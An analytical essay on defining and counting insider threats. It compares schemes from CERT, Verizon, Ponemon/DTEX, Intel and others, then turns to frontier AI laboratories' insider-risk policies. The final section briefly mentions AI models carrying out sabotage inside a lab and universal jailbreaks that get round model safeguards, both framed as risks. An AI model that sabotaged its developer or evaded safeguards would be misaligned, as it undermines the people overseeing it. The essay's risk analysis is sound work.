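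A reasonable way to decide how to respond to a deliberate breach without malice is to find out how common it is. If half the nurses on a ward share passwords at night, the login system doesn't work for them, and disciplining one nurse will leave the others sharing more discreetly. An emergency login that opens a record immediately and logs the nurse's own name would remove most of the reason for sharing. If only one nurse shares passwords and her colleagues manage within the rules, the hospital has more reason to ask what she was thinking.

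The official's case shows that design can fail through exceptions. Coyer reports in *Cyber Chief Turns to ChatGPT as Public AI Tools Tempt Executives* that CISA blocked ChatGPT on its systems, and that Gottumukkala used it under a temporary exception. The block would have prevented an ordinary employee's uploads, whatever the employee knew or intended, but someone had lifted it for Gottumukkala. Senior staff are often best placed to obtain such exceptions and also tend to handle the most sensitive documents, so an organisation that relies on technical limits has to be at least as careful about who can get them removed as about the limits themselves.

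## Compromised credentials: insider incident or outside attack?

An outsider who does harm by logging in with an employee's password has no authorised access, and the employee may have done nothing wrong. Most definitions of insider threat are written for cases where one person both has the access and causes the harm, so they don't make clear who the insider was, or whether there was one. Firms that publish annual figures on insider incidents have to decide whether to count these cases, and two of the best-known series use different rules.

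### Four ways to lose an account

A compromised credential is a real user's password, key or session in the hands of someone else. Suppose that an outsider gets hold of a shipping company's customer list through the account of one of these four employees:

- Irene takes a call from a man who claims to work on the company's help desk, and reads him her password.
- Omar does nothing at all. Thieves break into the supplier that runs the company's login system and copy his password from there.
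- Paul sells his password to a stranger for $2,000.
- Lena goes to collect a parcel without locking her screen, and a visitor sits down at her desk.

| Case | Who acted | Who had authorised access | Who was at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irene, tricked | The caller, with Irene's unwitting help | Irene | The caller; perhaps the company, if a password alone was enough to log in; perhaps Irene, if she knew the rule |
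| Omar, robbed | The thieves | Omar | The thieves; perhaps the supplier or the company |
| Paul, seller | Paul and the buyer | Paul | Paul and the buyer |
| Lena, away from her desk | The visitor, after Lena left the screen unlocked | Lena | The visitor; Lena too, if she knew she had to lock it |

The employee is the only person with authorised access in every case, because a trick, a theft or a sale transfers the password but not the company's permission. A definition based only on whether the account was authorised would count all four as insider incidents. One based on whether the person at the keyboard was authorised would count none, which is plainly wrong for Paul, because he is a malicious insider even if he never opens the customer list himself. His sale is also a case of collusion.

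Omar's case is the clearest outside attack of the four. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) describes a similar real campaign. Attackers obtained digital keys from Salesloft Drift, an application that companies connect to the sales platform Salesforce, and used them to take those companies' data from Salesforce. No employee of the victim companies had to open an email or reveal a password. Verizon traces many of the well-publicised cloud incidents of 2025 to weak authentication, such as having no second login step, or to accounts with more privileges than they needed. In such cases, any fault within the victim company more likely lies with whoever set up the accounts than with the person whose name was on them.

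Irene and Lena are harder to classify, and an attacker can combine their cases. In one trick that Verizon describes, the attacker floods an employee's inbox with unwanted email, contacts her on Microsoft Teams, posing as a member of the help desk, and asks her to share her desktop. He then works in her session on her machine, without needing her password. Security staff have little to detect, because he runs no malicious code and usually relies on remote-access tools that the company has approved.

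Whether Irene was at fault depends partly on what she knew. She read out the password on purpose, and she may well have known a rule against sharing passwords but assumed that the help desk was exempt. In that case, she was mistaken about who was calling, whereas a colleague who gave his password to a friend to save time would simply have broken the rule.

### Traitors and masqueraders

Detection researchers use separate terms for insiders like Paul and for impostors. According to *Insight into Insiders and IT*, Salem and colleagues divided malicious insiders into traitors and masqueraders in 2008. Traitors know the systems and security policies well and usually misuse their own credentials. Masqueraders act as another user, after stealing their credentials or exploiting a system flaw, and may know far less.

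On this scheme, the thief who copied Omar's password is a type of malicious insider, although he has never worked for the company. Anderson's 1980 classification, which the same survey describes, is clearer. His masqueraders can be external attackers who got past the security controls, or internal users who exploit a colleague's credentials. If a colleague, rather than a visitor, had sat down at Lena's desk, he would have been both a masquerader and an insider. "Masquerader" therefore describes how someone acts inside a system and does not specify whether he belongs to the organisation.

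The two types also overlap. An administrator who resets a colleague's password and then deletes files from the colleague's account is first a traitor and then a masquerader. Paul fits neither group well, since he betrayed the company but did nothing inside its systems.

Anderson considered masqueraders, who use someone else's account, easier to detect in a system's records than users who abuse their own privileges or administrators who know the security controls well enough to avoid them. This is plausible because an impostor does not know the habits of the person he is imitating. In one line of research, software learns which commands each user normally types on a Unix computer, then flags sessions that look different. A thief who searched all of an employee's folders at three in the morning might stand out, but the employee would be much harder to catch if he copied a list that he opened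 every day.

Neumann counts an intruder as an outsider until the intruder can pass for the employee he is impersonating, and proposes a Turing test to determine when that happens. In Turing's original test, a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In Neumann's version, the judge would have to tell the intruder from the real employee.

The idea is useful for thinking about detection, but it would be a poor basis for counting incidents. The classification would depend on who is judging. Someone who has shared an office with Omar for years might recognise an impostor from one email, while monitoring software might miss him for a month. It would also depend on how patient the thief is. One who spent three weeks reading Omar's correspondence before taking the customer list could count as an insider, while one who took it within ten minutes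 would remain an outsider, although the company lost the same list and neither thief had an employment contract or a job to lose.

Cole and Ring take a much broader view. Their classes of insider include "outside affiliates", untrusted people who get into an organisation's network by, for example, phishing an employee or using an unprotected wireless connection. This class seems to cover any intruder.

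### Credential theft in the Ponemon and DTEX reports

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, regularly studies what insider incidents cost. The study's current sponsor, DTEX, sells insider risk software. The institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) defines an insider-related incident as one that diminishes a company's core data, networks or enterprise systems, and adds attacks by "external actors who steal the credentials of legitimate employees/users", which it calls "imposter risk". The definition does not require the employee to have done anything, so it covers the theft of Omar's password as well as the deception of Irene.

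| Type of incident | Share of incidents | Yearly average per organisation | Average cost per incident | Yearly cost per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent | 53% | 13.8 | $747,107 | $10.3 million |
| Malicious | 27% | 6.3 | $742,125 | $4.7 million |
| Credential theft | 20% | 5.3 | $842,462 | $4.5 million |

Credential theft is the least common of the three types and the most expensive per incident. Excluding it would lower the study's headline figure from $19.5 million a year per organisation to about $15 million.

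The category predates DTEX's sponsorship. The Ponemon Institute's *2020 Cost of Insider Threats* (2020), which ObserveIT and IBM sponsored, already listed "a credential thief" beside negligent and malicious insiders. DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* calls the corresponding group "outsmarted employees (which includes credential theft)". The older label refers to the outsider who took the password. The newer one refers to the employee who lost it, which makes the group sound more like a type of insider. "Outsmarted" describes Irene well enough, but not Omar, because nobody tried to fool him.

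IBM's *What are insider threats?* gives falling for a phishing attack as an example of negligence, while the Ponemon Institute associates phishing with credential theft, because credential thieves commonly use it. A company that followed IBM in recording phishing incidents as negligence, and then compared itself with the Ponemon averages, could mistakenly conclude that its staff were unusually careless.

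DTEX has a commercial interest in a broad definition, since a higher total makes its products look like better value. Its website offers the full study, the Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* (2026), beside a claim that companies with an insider risk programme avoid seven incidents and save $8.2 million. That interest is a good reason to look at the three types separately before quoting the total, but it doesn't show that the institute chose the definition to please DTEX. The 2020 edition is some evidence that it did not, although the sponsors then also sold security products.

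The study also cannot show how common insider incidents are compared with other attacks, because every organisation in it had experienced one. Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* notes that all 354 organisations in the study had at least one material insider incident in the past year. The 20% for credential theft is a share of the incidents that the institute had already classified as insider incidents.

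### Internal and external actors in Verizon's reports

Verizon's annual report covers data breaches of every kind. It separates insiders from outsiders using VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, a coding scheme that records who was behind an incident and what they did. Internal actors are an organisation's own people, such as employees, independent contractors and interns. Partners are suppliers and other businesses with a relationship to the victim, and external actors are everyone else. Verizon's examples of external actors include former employees, whom CERT, CISA and NPSA all count as insiders.

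In the 2026 edition, which analysed more than 22,000 breaches, 88% of the actors were external, and internal actors appeared in 12% of breaches. The definitions do not mention stolen passwords, but the results show that Verizon counts attackers who use them as external. In its group of "basic web application attacks", where the use of stolen credentials is the most common method, all the actors are external (to the nearest per cent). Verizon also has an explicit rule that if an attacker gets in through a partner, the partner is not the actor, because "the partner has to initiate the incident". By the same reasoning, Irene would not be the actor, because she did not initiate anything.

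*Threat Actors* (2014), an older page of VERIS coding rules, comes closer to her case. An employee is not an actor if their only part in a breach was a contributory error, such as misconfiguring an application that someone else later attacked. But an employee whose inappropriate behaviour helped the breach to happen, for instance by violating a policy, is an actor. If this rule also applies to passwords, Irene is not an actor so long as she made an honest mistake, but Lena could be one if she left her screen unlocked in breach of company policy. Coders would therefore have to distinguish mistakes from broken rules, which is as difficult here as separating accidents from negligence.

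Paul is an internal actor on any reading of the rule, and a coder can also record the buyer because VERIS allows more than one actor per incident. A deceived employee is classified differently. Verizon's guide to insider scenarios describes social attacks as those in which "human assets are compromised", while in misuse the insiders are the threat actors. Irene is therefore recorded as a compromised asset, much like a server that someone has broken into.

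VERIS makes a similar distinction for equipment. In its worked examples, *Topic Specific Guidance* codes a lost laptop as an error by an internal actor and a laptop stolen from someone's car as a physical attack by an external actor. CERT classifies both lost and stolen equipment as unintentional insider threats, along with break-ins that begin with a phishing email.

Verizon's insider share would be much higher if Verizon counted stolen credentials as insider incidents, as the Ponemon Institute does. Internal actors were involved in roughly 2,700 breaches, or 12% of the total. About 2,600 breaches began with the abuse of credentials, and adding those would raise the share to about 24%. About 7,000 breaches involved stolen credentials at some stage, and adding all of those could raise it above 40%. These estimates are rough and probably too high, because some of the credentials will have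 belonged to customers or software, and some of the breaches may already be counted as involving an insider.

The figure for credential abuse depends on how Verizon classifies deception. It fell to 13% of known first steps in the 2026 edition, and Security Point Break (2026) reports that part of the fall came from separating out pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to win someone's trust. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) puts pretexting at 6% and phishing at 16%. The call to Irene was pretexting, so whether her case counts toward the stolen-credentials total depends on whether the coder starts with the call or the login.

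Verizon's 2026 edition also reports a "human element" in 62% of breaches, a figure readers could easily mistake for the share involving insiders. DomainTools reproduces the previous year's components: credential abuse (32%), social attacks (23%), errors (14%) and interaction with malicious software (7%). Most of these involve an outsider exploiting someone's account or mistake.

Verizon calculates its shares only from breaches that someone detected and that reached one of its contributors. It acknowledges that common attacks such as ransomware may be overrepresented, which would raise the external share. DTEX is one of those contributors, so the same password theft could count as an insider incident in the study DTEX sponsors and as an external attack in Verizon's.

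### Two hundred incidents

The effect of these rules is easier to see with a fixed set of incidents. Suppose that a company records 200 in a year:

- 30 malicious acts by staff
- 70 mistakes by staff
- 60 logins by outsiders with stolen staff passwords, 40 of them after someone had tricked a member of staff
- 40 other outside attacks, such as break-ins through unpatched software

| What the company counts as an insider incident | Number | Share of 200 |
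|---|---|---|
| Malicious acts by staff | 30 | 15% |
| The above and staff mistakes | 100 | 50% |
| The above and stolen logins that followed a trick | 140 | 70% |
| The above and all other logins with stolen staff passwords | 160 | 80% |

Verizon's rule gives about 50%, assuming none of the 40 people who were tricked had broken a policy. The Ponemon Institute's rule gives 80%. CERT's would give close to 70%, because it includes deceived employees but requires an insider to have acted or failed to act.

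The 70% figure is the hardest of these to calculate, because the company has to find out how each thief obtained the password, which Verizon notes is often unknown. The thief may have used phishing or malicious software that collects saved passwords, or bought the password from someone who stole it in an earlier breach. If the company could trace only 30 of the 60 passwords, and found that 20 of those were obtained by tricking someone, it would know only that the share was between 60% and 75%.

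Comparisons over time are also difficult. Suppose the company gives everyone a physical security key, and the number of stolen logins falls from 60 to 10 the following year while everything else stays the same, leaving 150 incidents in total. Under the rule that counts only acts and mistakes by staff, the insider share rises from 50% to 67%. Under the rule that includes stolen passwords, it falls from 80% to 73%. A director who saw only the first pair of percentages might think the staff had become less trustworthy, although their behavior had not changed. The company would do better to report the number of incidents of each kind.

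### Whether stolen credentials belong in the count

The main argument for counting compromised credentials as insider incidents, as for broad definitions in general, is that the same controls work against different kinds of harm. If an employee's account starts exporting the customer list at night, the analyst on duty can't tell whether the employee or a thief is using it, and should suspend the session and phone the employee either way. Verizon finds that attackers increasingly use virtual private networks and desktop-sharing tools, which staff also use to work from home, so attackers are becoming harder to distinguish from staff.

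The Ponemon Institute estimates that tighter control of powerful accounts saves an organisation $6.1 million on average, and software that flags unusual user behaviour saves $5.1 million. These estimates warrant some caution, given what the sponsor sells, but it makes sense that a company gains from using such tools against both insiders and intruders.

The argument against treating stolen credentials as an insider incident is that many of the measures in an insider programme do nothing about a thief. SANS notes that organisations begin with background checks to deal with malicious insiders. A check on Omar reveals nothing about the people who will steal his password, and the company cannot discipline or dismiss them. Verizon recommends reviewing recent activity when someone with access to sensitive data resigns, and reports that this has uncovered numerous breaches. Such a review would uncover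 a thief only if he was using the account of someone who was leaving.

The Ponemon Institute's own founder proposes remedies for credential theft that support this objection. *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (Ponemon, 2026) recommends password managers, training to recognise phishing, monitoring for unusual logins, and a second login step that a phisher cannot easily intercept, such as a physical key. A company would want all of these against outside attackers even if it trusted its staff completely. Only the training is meant to change how employees behave, and it would not have helped Omar.

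A misleading label can also cause a company to spend money in the wrong place. If the directors of the company with 200 incidents hear that insiders are behind 80% of them, they may pay for more thorough background checks. Those checks could prevent at most the 30 malicious acts, apart from screening out the occasional careless recruit. The security keys prevented 50 incidents. It is also somewhat unfair to Omar to record an "insider incident" against his account.

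The objection seems stronger than the argument for inclusion, because sharing tools doesn't make the thief an insider. It would be better to treat him as an external actor and record separately whose credential he used and how he got it (by trickery, theft, purchase, an unlocked machine, or unknown means). The same entries would work if he hijacked an AI agent's credentials instead of a person's. They also keep a record of the 40 cases in which someone deceived a member of staff, which the company needs to plan its training.

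VERIS already allows most of this. Verizon's *DBIR Report 2022* (2022) explains that one breach can have several labels for what the attacker did. Five breaches that each involved phishing, a keylogger and stolen credentials would add five to each of those three totals. The scheme also accepts "unknown" as an actor. On the day the customer list disappears, Paul's case may look like Omar's, so the company can record the actor as unknown. If investigators later find the $2,000, they can add Paul as an internal actor without changing the rest of the record.

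## The same incidents sorted under each scheme

A single label such as "malicious insider" or "credential theft" describes only one aspect of an incident. Some researchers and companies instead record several attributes for each incident. In 2002 Magklaras and Furnell used three: the insider's role in the computer system, the reason for the misuse, and the level at which the misuse left traces (operating system, network or hardware). *Insight into Insiders and IT* combines their idea with other taxonomies in a larger scheme.

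### Six questions about one incident

The scheme classifies each incident by who, what, when, where, why and how. The possible answers come from existing taxonomies chosen to overlap as little as possible. An analyst first decides whether the incident was malicious or unintentional, because the two types have different sets of answers.

The malicious example is a contractor who worked unsupervised night shifts as a hospital security guard and led a hacking group. He used his key to enter a locked room with the computer that controlled the heating and air conditioning. Over two days he accessed this computer remotely five times, ran password-cracking programs and installed a botnet (software for controlling many machines at once) to attack an outside target. The heating system became unstable and failed for an hour. He also got into a nurses' station computer that held medical and billing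 records.

| Question | What it records | Answer for the guard |
|---|---|---|
| What | The harm, largely in CERT's terms | Miscellaneous: an outage, unauthorised use of computers and some aspects of fraud |
| How | Whether the insider used access he had or gained access he lacked | Used his authorised entry to the room to gain unauthorised access to the computer |
| Why | Whether he was self-motivated, recruited or planted, and his motive | Planted; apparently financial, possibly personal |
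| Who | His profile, contract and role in the computer systems | External contractor with physical access; "hacker" type; some traits of a high-end insider; no system role |
| Where | The level at which defenders might detect the attack | Operating system, network and physical entry |
| When | How long it lasted, and whether it came before or after he left the job | Two days; before he left |

This record is much more useful than the label "malicious insider". The answer to "how" shows that a key to the room was enough to reach the computer. The answer to "where" suggests that door records and network monitoring could both have revealed him.

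The answers to "why" are less reliable. The planted category comes from Cole and Ring's taxonomy, which defines a planted insider as someone whom a malicious organisation selects, trains and places with the victim. The guard led his group, and the case does not show that anyone placed him. The authors infer that he took the job for the access, which is plausible, but another analyst could reasonably call him self-motivated. They also suggest that his motive was personal if he acted out of curiosity, but Cole and Ring used "personal" mainly for blackmail.

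The paper's unintentional example seems to contain a mistake. Employees who had received training clicked on a link in a phishing email about benefits, and the attackers stole a few megabytes of data. Under "where", the paper explains how defenders might detect the "DDoS attack" that followed, meaning an attempt to overwhelm a system with traffic. The case as described includes no such attack, but the guard's case does, so the entry may be left over from his.

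The scheme's first step is also a problem. The analyst has to choose one of two categories before answering any of the six questions, but Viktor, the engineer coerced through threats to his parents, fits neither.

### Intel's field guide

Intel's scheme classifies insider threats by pairing 13 types of person, which it calls threat agents, with nine types of harmful event. Intel marks 60 of the 117 possible pairs as the most likely. For example, it marks sabotage and violence for a terrorist, but not fraud. Intel based the marks on case histories, incident databases and law enforcement records, but doesn't give the number of cases behind each one, so readers can't tell a common pair from one that only just qualified.

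The guide groups the 13 types by intent:

- Non-hostile: reckless insider, untrained or distracted insider, outward sympathiser (someone who uses the company's systems to attack others for an outside cause)
- Unknown: supplier, partner
- Hostile: irrational individual, thief, disgruntled insider, activist, terrorist, organised crime, competitor, nation state

The nine events are accidental leaks, misuse, fraud, physical theft, violence, sabotage, product alteration, opportunistic data theft and espionage.

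Separating reckless from distracted insiders improves on a single "unintentional" category. A reckless insider deliberately gets around a safeguard to save time, while a distracted one misuses it by mistake. However, Intel marks the same three events for both (accidental leaks, misuse and product alteration), so an employer cannot tell from the event which type it is dealing with. Intel marks all nine events for disgruntled insiders, including accidental leaks, so the matrix does not narrow down what a disgruntled insider might do.

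Intel classifies former staff by who received the information. Someone who leaves and sells secrets to a competitor becomes a "competitor". Intel seems to treat some current staff the same way. In one of its scenarios, a manager with gambling debts helps a crime syndicate steal prototypes, and Intel describes him as a member of organised crime. By the same logic, the engineer whose parents are under threat would be a "nation state", a hostile type. Classifying people this way helps a company estimate the skill and money behind an attack, but it misdescribes the engineer.

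The guide is inconsistent about organised crime. Its matrix marks physical theft but not violence, while its written profile lists violence but not physical theft. Someone using the guide to choose controls would get different advice from the matrix than from the profile.

The hospital guard is hard to classify by type of person. The botnet resembles the work of an outward sympathiser, but nothing in the case shows that he had a cause. He might also be a thief, if he wanted to sell the records. The incident is easier to classify by type of event, because Intel's "misuse" covers any use of company resources that bypasses security rules.

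### The Insider Threat Matrix

The Insider Threat Matrix is newer and much more detailed. According to Proofpoint, a security company that sponsors it, its makers launched it at the Black Hat security conference in 2024. An organisation called Forscie governs it, and Proofpoint puts its current size at more than 800 entries in five categories:

- motive: why the person acted
- means: what made the act possible
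- preparation: what the person did beforehand
- infringement: the harmful or forbidden act itself
- anti-forensics: attempts to hide or destroy the evidence

James, one of the framework's two creators, used to work for London's Metropolitan Police, and Security Blue Team's *Framework for Mapping Insider Threat Launches* notes that the framework borrows terms from policing. The creators want security teams to use it like MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. A team links each of its detection rules to an entry and can then see which entries have no rule.

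Under these five headings, the guard's key and unsupervised shifts would count as means, cracking passwords as preparation, and installing the botnet and opening the nurses' computer as infringements. An investigator could fill in those three headings without deciding whether he was planted. His motive would stay unknown, and nothing in the case falls under anti-forensics.

The Matrix mainly adds the order of events to the six questions. It separates what someone did before the harmful act from the act itself, and an employer can prevent harm only if it notices the earlier steps. But the Matrix has more than 800 entries, so two investigators could easily choose different ones for the same behaviour.

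Catalogues of insider threats differ on whether to include motive. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense leaves it out of its knowledge base of insiders' techniques. The first version covered only what insiders do on computer systems, so it also excluded workplace violence and carrying documents out of the building. The second added some non-technical warning signs. *VISTA* (Renaud, 2023) argues that a taxonomy should cover what motivates and causes each type of threat, so that employers can match the remedy to the person. Both approaches suit their purposes, because a detection rule can use only what a computer can record, while a manager deciding whether to give an employee a fair hearing or lock their account needs some idea of why they acted.

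### Whether analysts would agree

A scheme is reliable only if different people give the same incident the same label. No published study appears to have had independent analysts code the same insider incidents under any of these schemes and compared the results. Researchers have measured agreement on narrower tasks, such as scoring emails for signs of insider risk, but high agreement on those tasks would not show that analysts agree on whether a guard was planted.

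Such a study would have to allow for agreement by chance, which can be high when one label is much more common than the others. Imagine two analysts who each sort 100 incidents into 80 unintentional and 20 malicious, and who agree on 80 of them. If they had assigned their labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 68% of incidents on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is the share of the remaining possible agreement that they achieved:

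(0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

This is much less impressive than 80%. Each analyst called 20 incidents malicious, but they agreed on only 10 of these.

Using several attributes gives analysts more chances to disagree. If they agreed on each of six questions 90% of the time, and their disagreements were independent, they would give identical answers to all six for only about 53% of incidents. A study should report agreement on each question separately, because a low combined figure can hide good agreement on individual questions. Agreement would probably be high on "when", which depends mainly on dates, and lowest on "why".

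### Eight incidents under six schemes

Consider eight incidents at an imaginary US government agency that designs satellites:

- Former employee: a resentful engineer who left a year ago deletes designs, using an account that nobody closed.
- Tricked employee: a clerk reads her password to a caller posing as the help desk, and he copies staff records.
- Stolen password: thieves exploit a flaw that nobody knew about, take an employee's password from the supplier of the login system, and copy staff records.
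- Vendor's error: a payroll vendor's technician, who has an account at the agency, posts staff records on a public page by mistake.
- Coerced employee: an engineer copies designs for foreign officers who have threatened to imprison his parents.
- Lawful whistleblower: an engineer gives the agency's inspector general evidence of falsified tests, through the proper channel.
- Violent act: an employee punches a colleague in the office.
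- Sale of secrets: an employee sells designs to a foreign manufacturer.

In the table, "unclear" means the scheme's wording does not settle whether the incident counts. Unlike CERT's, NPSA's definitions do not list types, so the NPSA column shows only whether the event was deliberate.

| Incident | CERT | Task force | CISA | NPSA | Verizon | Ponemon and DTEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former employee | Yes: IT sabotage | Unclear: his permission has ended | Yes: intentional | Yes: deliberate | No: external actor | Unclear: malicious if former staff count |
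| Tricked employee | Yes: unintentional | Unclear: she may not have "used" her access | Yes: accidental | Yes: not deliberate | No: external actor | Yes: credential theft |
| Stolen password | No: no insider acted | No: no insider acted | Unclear: perhaps an indirect third-party threat | No: no insider acted | No: external actor | Yes: credential theft |
| Vendor's error | Yes: unintentional | Yes: unwitting | Yes: accidental or third-party | Yes: not deliberate | No: partner | Unclear: negligent if vendors' staff count |
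| Coerced employee | Yes: espionage | Yes: witting | Unclear: no type fits | Yes: deliberate | Yes: internal actor, with an external one | Unclear: malicious if a deliberate act is enough |
| Lawful whistleblower | Unclear: no exclusion | No: the 2011 order protects the disclosure | Unclear: no exclusion | Unclear: depends on what counts as harm | Unclear: depends on whether the disclosure was a breach | Unclear: depends on what counts as harm |
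| Violent act | Yes: workplace violence | Unclear: he may not have "used" his access | Yes: workplace violence | Yes: deliberate | No: no data breach | No: no harm to data or systems |
| Sale of secrets | Yes: theft of intellectual property | Yes: witting | Yes: intentional and collusive | Yes: deliberate | Yes: internal actor | Yes: malicious |

Only the sale of secrets clearly counts under all six schemes. The seller has current access, acts on purpose, gains from the sale and takes information, so the case meets every condition in any of the schemes.

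Verizon's rules clearly count two of the eight incidents, while CERT's and NPSA's clearly count six. The task force and the Ponemon Institute each clearly count three, but only the sale of secrets is common to both. The task force's other two are the vendor's error and the coerced employee, and the Ponemon Institute's are the tricked employee and the stolen password.

The schemes disagree about the former employee mostly because their definitions use different tenses. CERT, CISA and NPSA include people who once had access, but the National Insider Threat Task Force's definition refers to a person who has it. The task force does not seem to apply this strictly, since the examples in one of its guides include a retired scientist who recruited former colleagues to steal trade secrets. However, those colleagues still worked for his former employer, so the theft would count as an insider case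 even if he did not count as an insider. Verizon excludes the former employee under a separate rule that treats former staff as external.

The task force's definition is hard to apply to the tricked employee and the violent act because of the word "use". The clerk gave away her password but never opened the records herself, and an employee who punches a colleague may not be using his access at all. If entering the building counts as using access, the definition covers the punch, but it also covers almost anything else an employee does in the building. CISA avoids both problems by listing phishing among its examples of accidents and by listing workplace violence separately.

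How CISA would classify the stolen password depends on its category of indirect third-party threats. The supplier's flaw fits that category, but no insider did anything. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust, who commented for SecureWorld on the revised guide, divides insider incidents into malicious, negligent and compromised. Under his scheme, the case would clearly count as compromised.

Whether the vendor's error counts as an insider incident depends on where a scheme draws the organisation's boundary. CERT counts business partners with access as insiders, whereas Verizon puts partners in a separate category. In another of the task force's examples, foreign nationals working in a partnership stole a critical software program and set up a competing firm. The victim dismissed more than 700 of its 900 employees, and its value fell from $1.4 billion to $87 million. A company that counted only its own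 staff as insiders could leave such a loss out of its insider figures.

All six schemes could cover the coerced employee, but what he did is hard to classify under them. CERT labels incidents by the harm, so its label fits whatever his reasons were, provided that "malicious" requires only a deliberate misuse of access, as in CERT's 2018 guide. CISA's intentional type doesn't fit, because it requires motives he lacks.

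The whistleblower accounts for five of the 13 unclear cells. The task force's "no" comes from the executive order's exclusion, not from its definition. Under the other five schemes, the answer depends largely on whether exposing an agency's misconduct harms the agency. Her disclosure could embarrass the agency's managers and still help the agency build safer satellites.

### What several attributes gain and cost

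If the agency recorded only whether each incident involved an insider, nobody could later convert its count from one scheme to another. Conversion would require a few more attributes, the most useful being the actor's relationship to the agency, whether his access was current, whose credential he used, whether he acted deliberately, and what kind of harm followed. From the same eight records, an analyst could then count two clear cases under Verizon's scheme or six under CERT's, and list the incidents that account for the difference.

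The description of the Software Engineering Institute's 2025 podcast *Getting the Most Out of Your Insider Risk Data with IIDES* attributes about 35% of data breaches to insider incidents, while Verizon found internal actors in 12% of breaches in 2026. Shared attributes would let readers work out how much of that gap comes from the definitions.

Recording several attributes also helps different departments work on one case. Security Today reports that CISA's revised guide recommends groups with members from physical security, personnel, IT, legal and privacy teams. In the guard's case, physical security could supply the door records, personnel his contract and IT the network logs, without first settling on an overall label.

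An investigator can choose one label in a minute, but may need weeks to answer six questions and may lack the information to answer some of them. Coding the guard as "planted" shows how easily an analyst guesses when evidence is missing, so a form needs an "unknown" option for every attribute, not only for intent.

Detailed schemes also leave few cases in each category. Six questions with four possible answers each would produce 4,096 combinations, more than the roughly 3,000 incidents in CERT's collection. Most combinations would contain no cases, so an analyst looking for patterns would have to compare one or two attributes at a time.

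Pooling cases from many organisations would reduce this problem. CERT's insider risk team has developed a standard for doing so, the Insider Incident Data Expression Standard (IIDES). According to GovEvents' *New Data Exchange Standard Eases Insider Incident Data Collection*, it covers technical, non-technical and organisational information and the response to the incident, and lets organisations remove identifying details before sharing a case. A common format makes records easier to combine, but the combined figures will be reliable only if contributors interpret the fields the same way. A sensible first test would be to give the same 50 case files to analysts at several organisations and compare their entries field by field.

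## Staff of frontier AI laboratories: which categories fit and which do not

Frontier AI laboratories have written their own descriptions of the insiders they try to stop, mostly in policies on catastrophic risk. These policies classify staff mainly by what they can access, and only slightly by intent, which CISA and most other schemes put first.

### Basic and sophisticated insiders at Anthropic

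Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, bases its security measures on what a model can do. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. To meet the standard, Anthropic must show that it is highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal the model's weights.

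The attackers in the standard's scope include criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees". A footnote classifies insider risk by access to systems that process model weights. "Sophisticated insider risk" comes from an insider who has persistent access to those systems or can request time-limited access, and "basic insider risk" comes from one who has neither kind of access. The standard covers only basic insider risk, and it also excludes insiders whom a state has compromised.

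Anthropic uses "sophisticated" to describe an insider's access, though the word usually describes skill. A junior engineer who can request an hour on a machine that runs the model counts as sophisticated, while a former intelligence-agency hacker who now works in sales counts as basic. This makes some sense, because the engineer needs much less skill to get at the weights. But the two definitions overlap. Someone who is entitled to request access but has never done so is basic because he has no access today, and also sophisticated because he can ask for it. Anthropic presumably means to count him as sophisticated.

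The footnote does not define a state-compromised insider. If Viktor, the engineer whose parents were threatened by foreign officers, worked at Anthropic and could not reach the weights, his level of access would make him a basic insider, but the officers' involvement would put him out of scope. Nobody at the company would know about the officers until he reported them, so in practice he would face the same controls as his colleagues.

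It is also unclear whom the term "internal employees" covers. CERT would count a cloud provider's data centre technician as an insider if he had authorised access to the computers that store the weights. Anthropic's policy covers suppliers and partners' computer systems under separate headings, so a theft by the technician could count as a supplier's failure.

### The change of May 2025

Before version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, the ASL-3 standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from its scope. Version 2.2 excluded more people, for example an engineer with access to the weights who wanted to sell them for his own profit, with no state involved, although Anthropic (2026), in its history of the policy, calls the change a minor revision to a footnote. Also in May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, its first such release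 according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two dangers that triggered the standard. For weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets round a model's safeguards on almost any request, than through theft. It added that the relatively few employees who could steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. For models able to automate the work of a junior AI researcher, it mostly worried that the models themselves would carry out sabotage inside the company, which doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

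The second reason seems sound for the danger it addresses. The first is weaker, because even if few employees could steal the model, one who published the weights would give anybody with enough computing power access to the model without safeguards. If 100 employees could do this, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would is about 1% a year. Whether that risk is negligible depends on how long a typical jailbreak lasts before Anthropic blocks it, and on how the harm from such a jailbreak compares with that of a 1% annual chance of permanent exposure.

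The footnote's exclusion mostly limits what Anthropic has to demonstrate before it can claim to meet the ASL-3 standard. Several of the ASL-3 controls that Anthropic said in October 2024 it was planning would still hinder the people whom the footnote excludes. An engineer who wanted to reach the weights would need to give a justification, use a hardware key and get another employee's approval, and the access would expire. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights as bait. These plans were non-binding, but the footnote commits the company to strengthening its protections against insiders.

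### Version 3 and the chief executive

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. For future models, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, replaces the fixed lists of controls with the arguments a developer should be able to make. The most demanding argument applies once AI can do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams. The developer should then show that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" would gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls on employees and contractors, including the chief executive.

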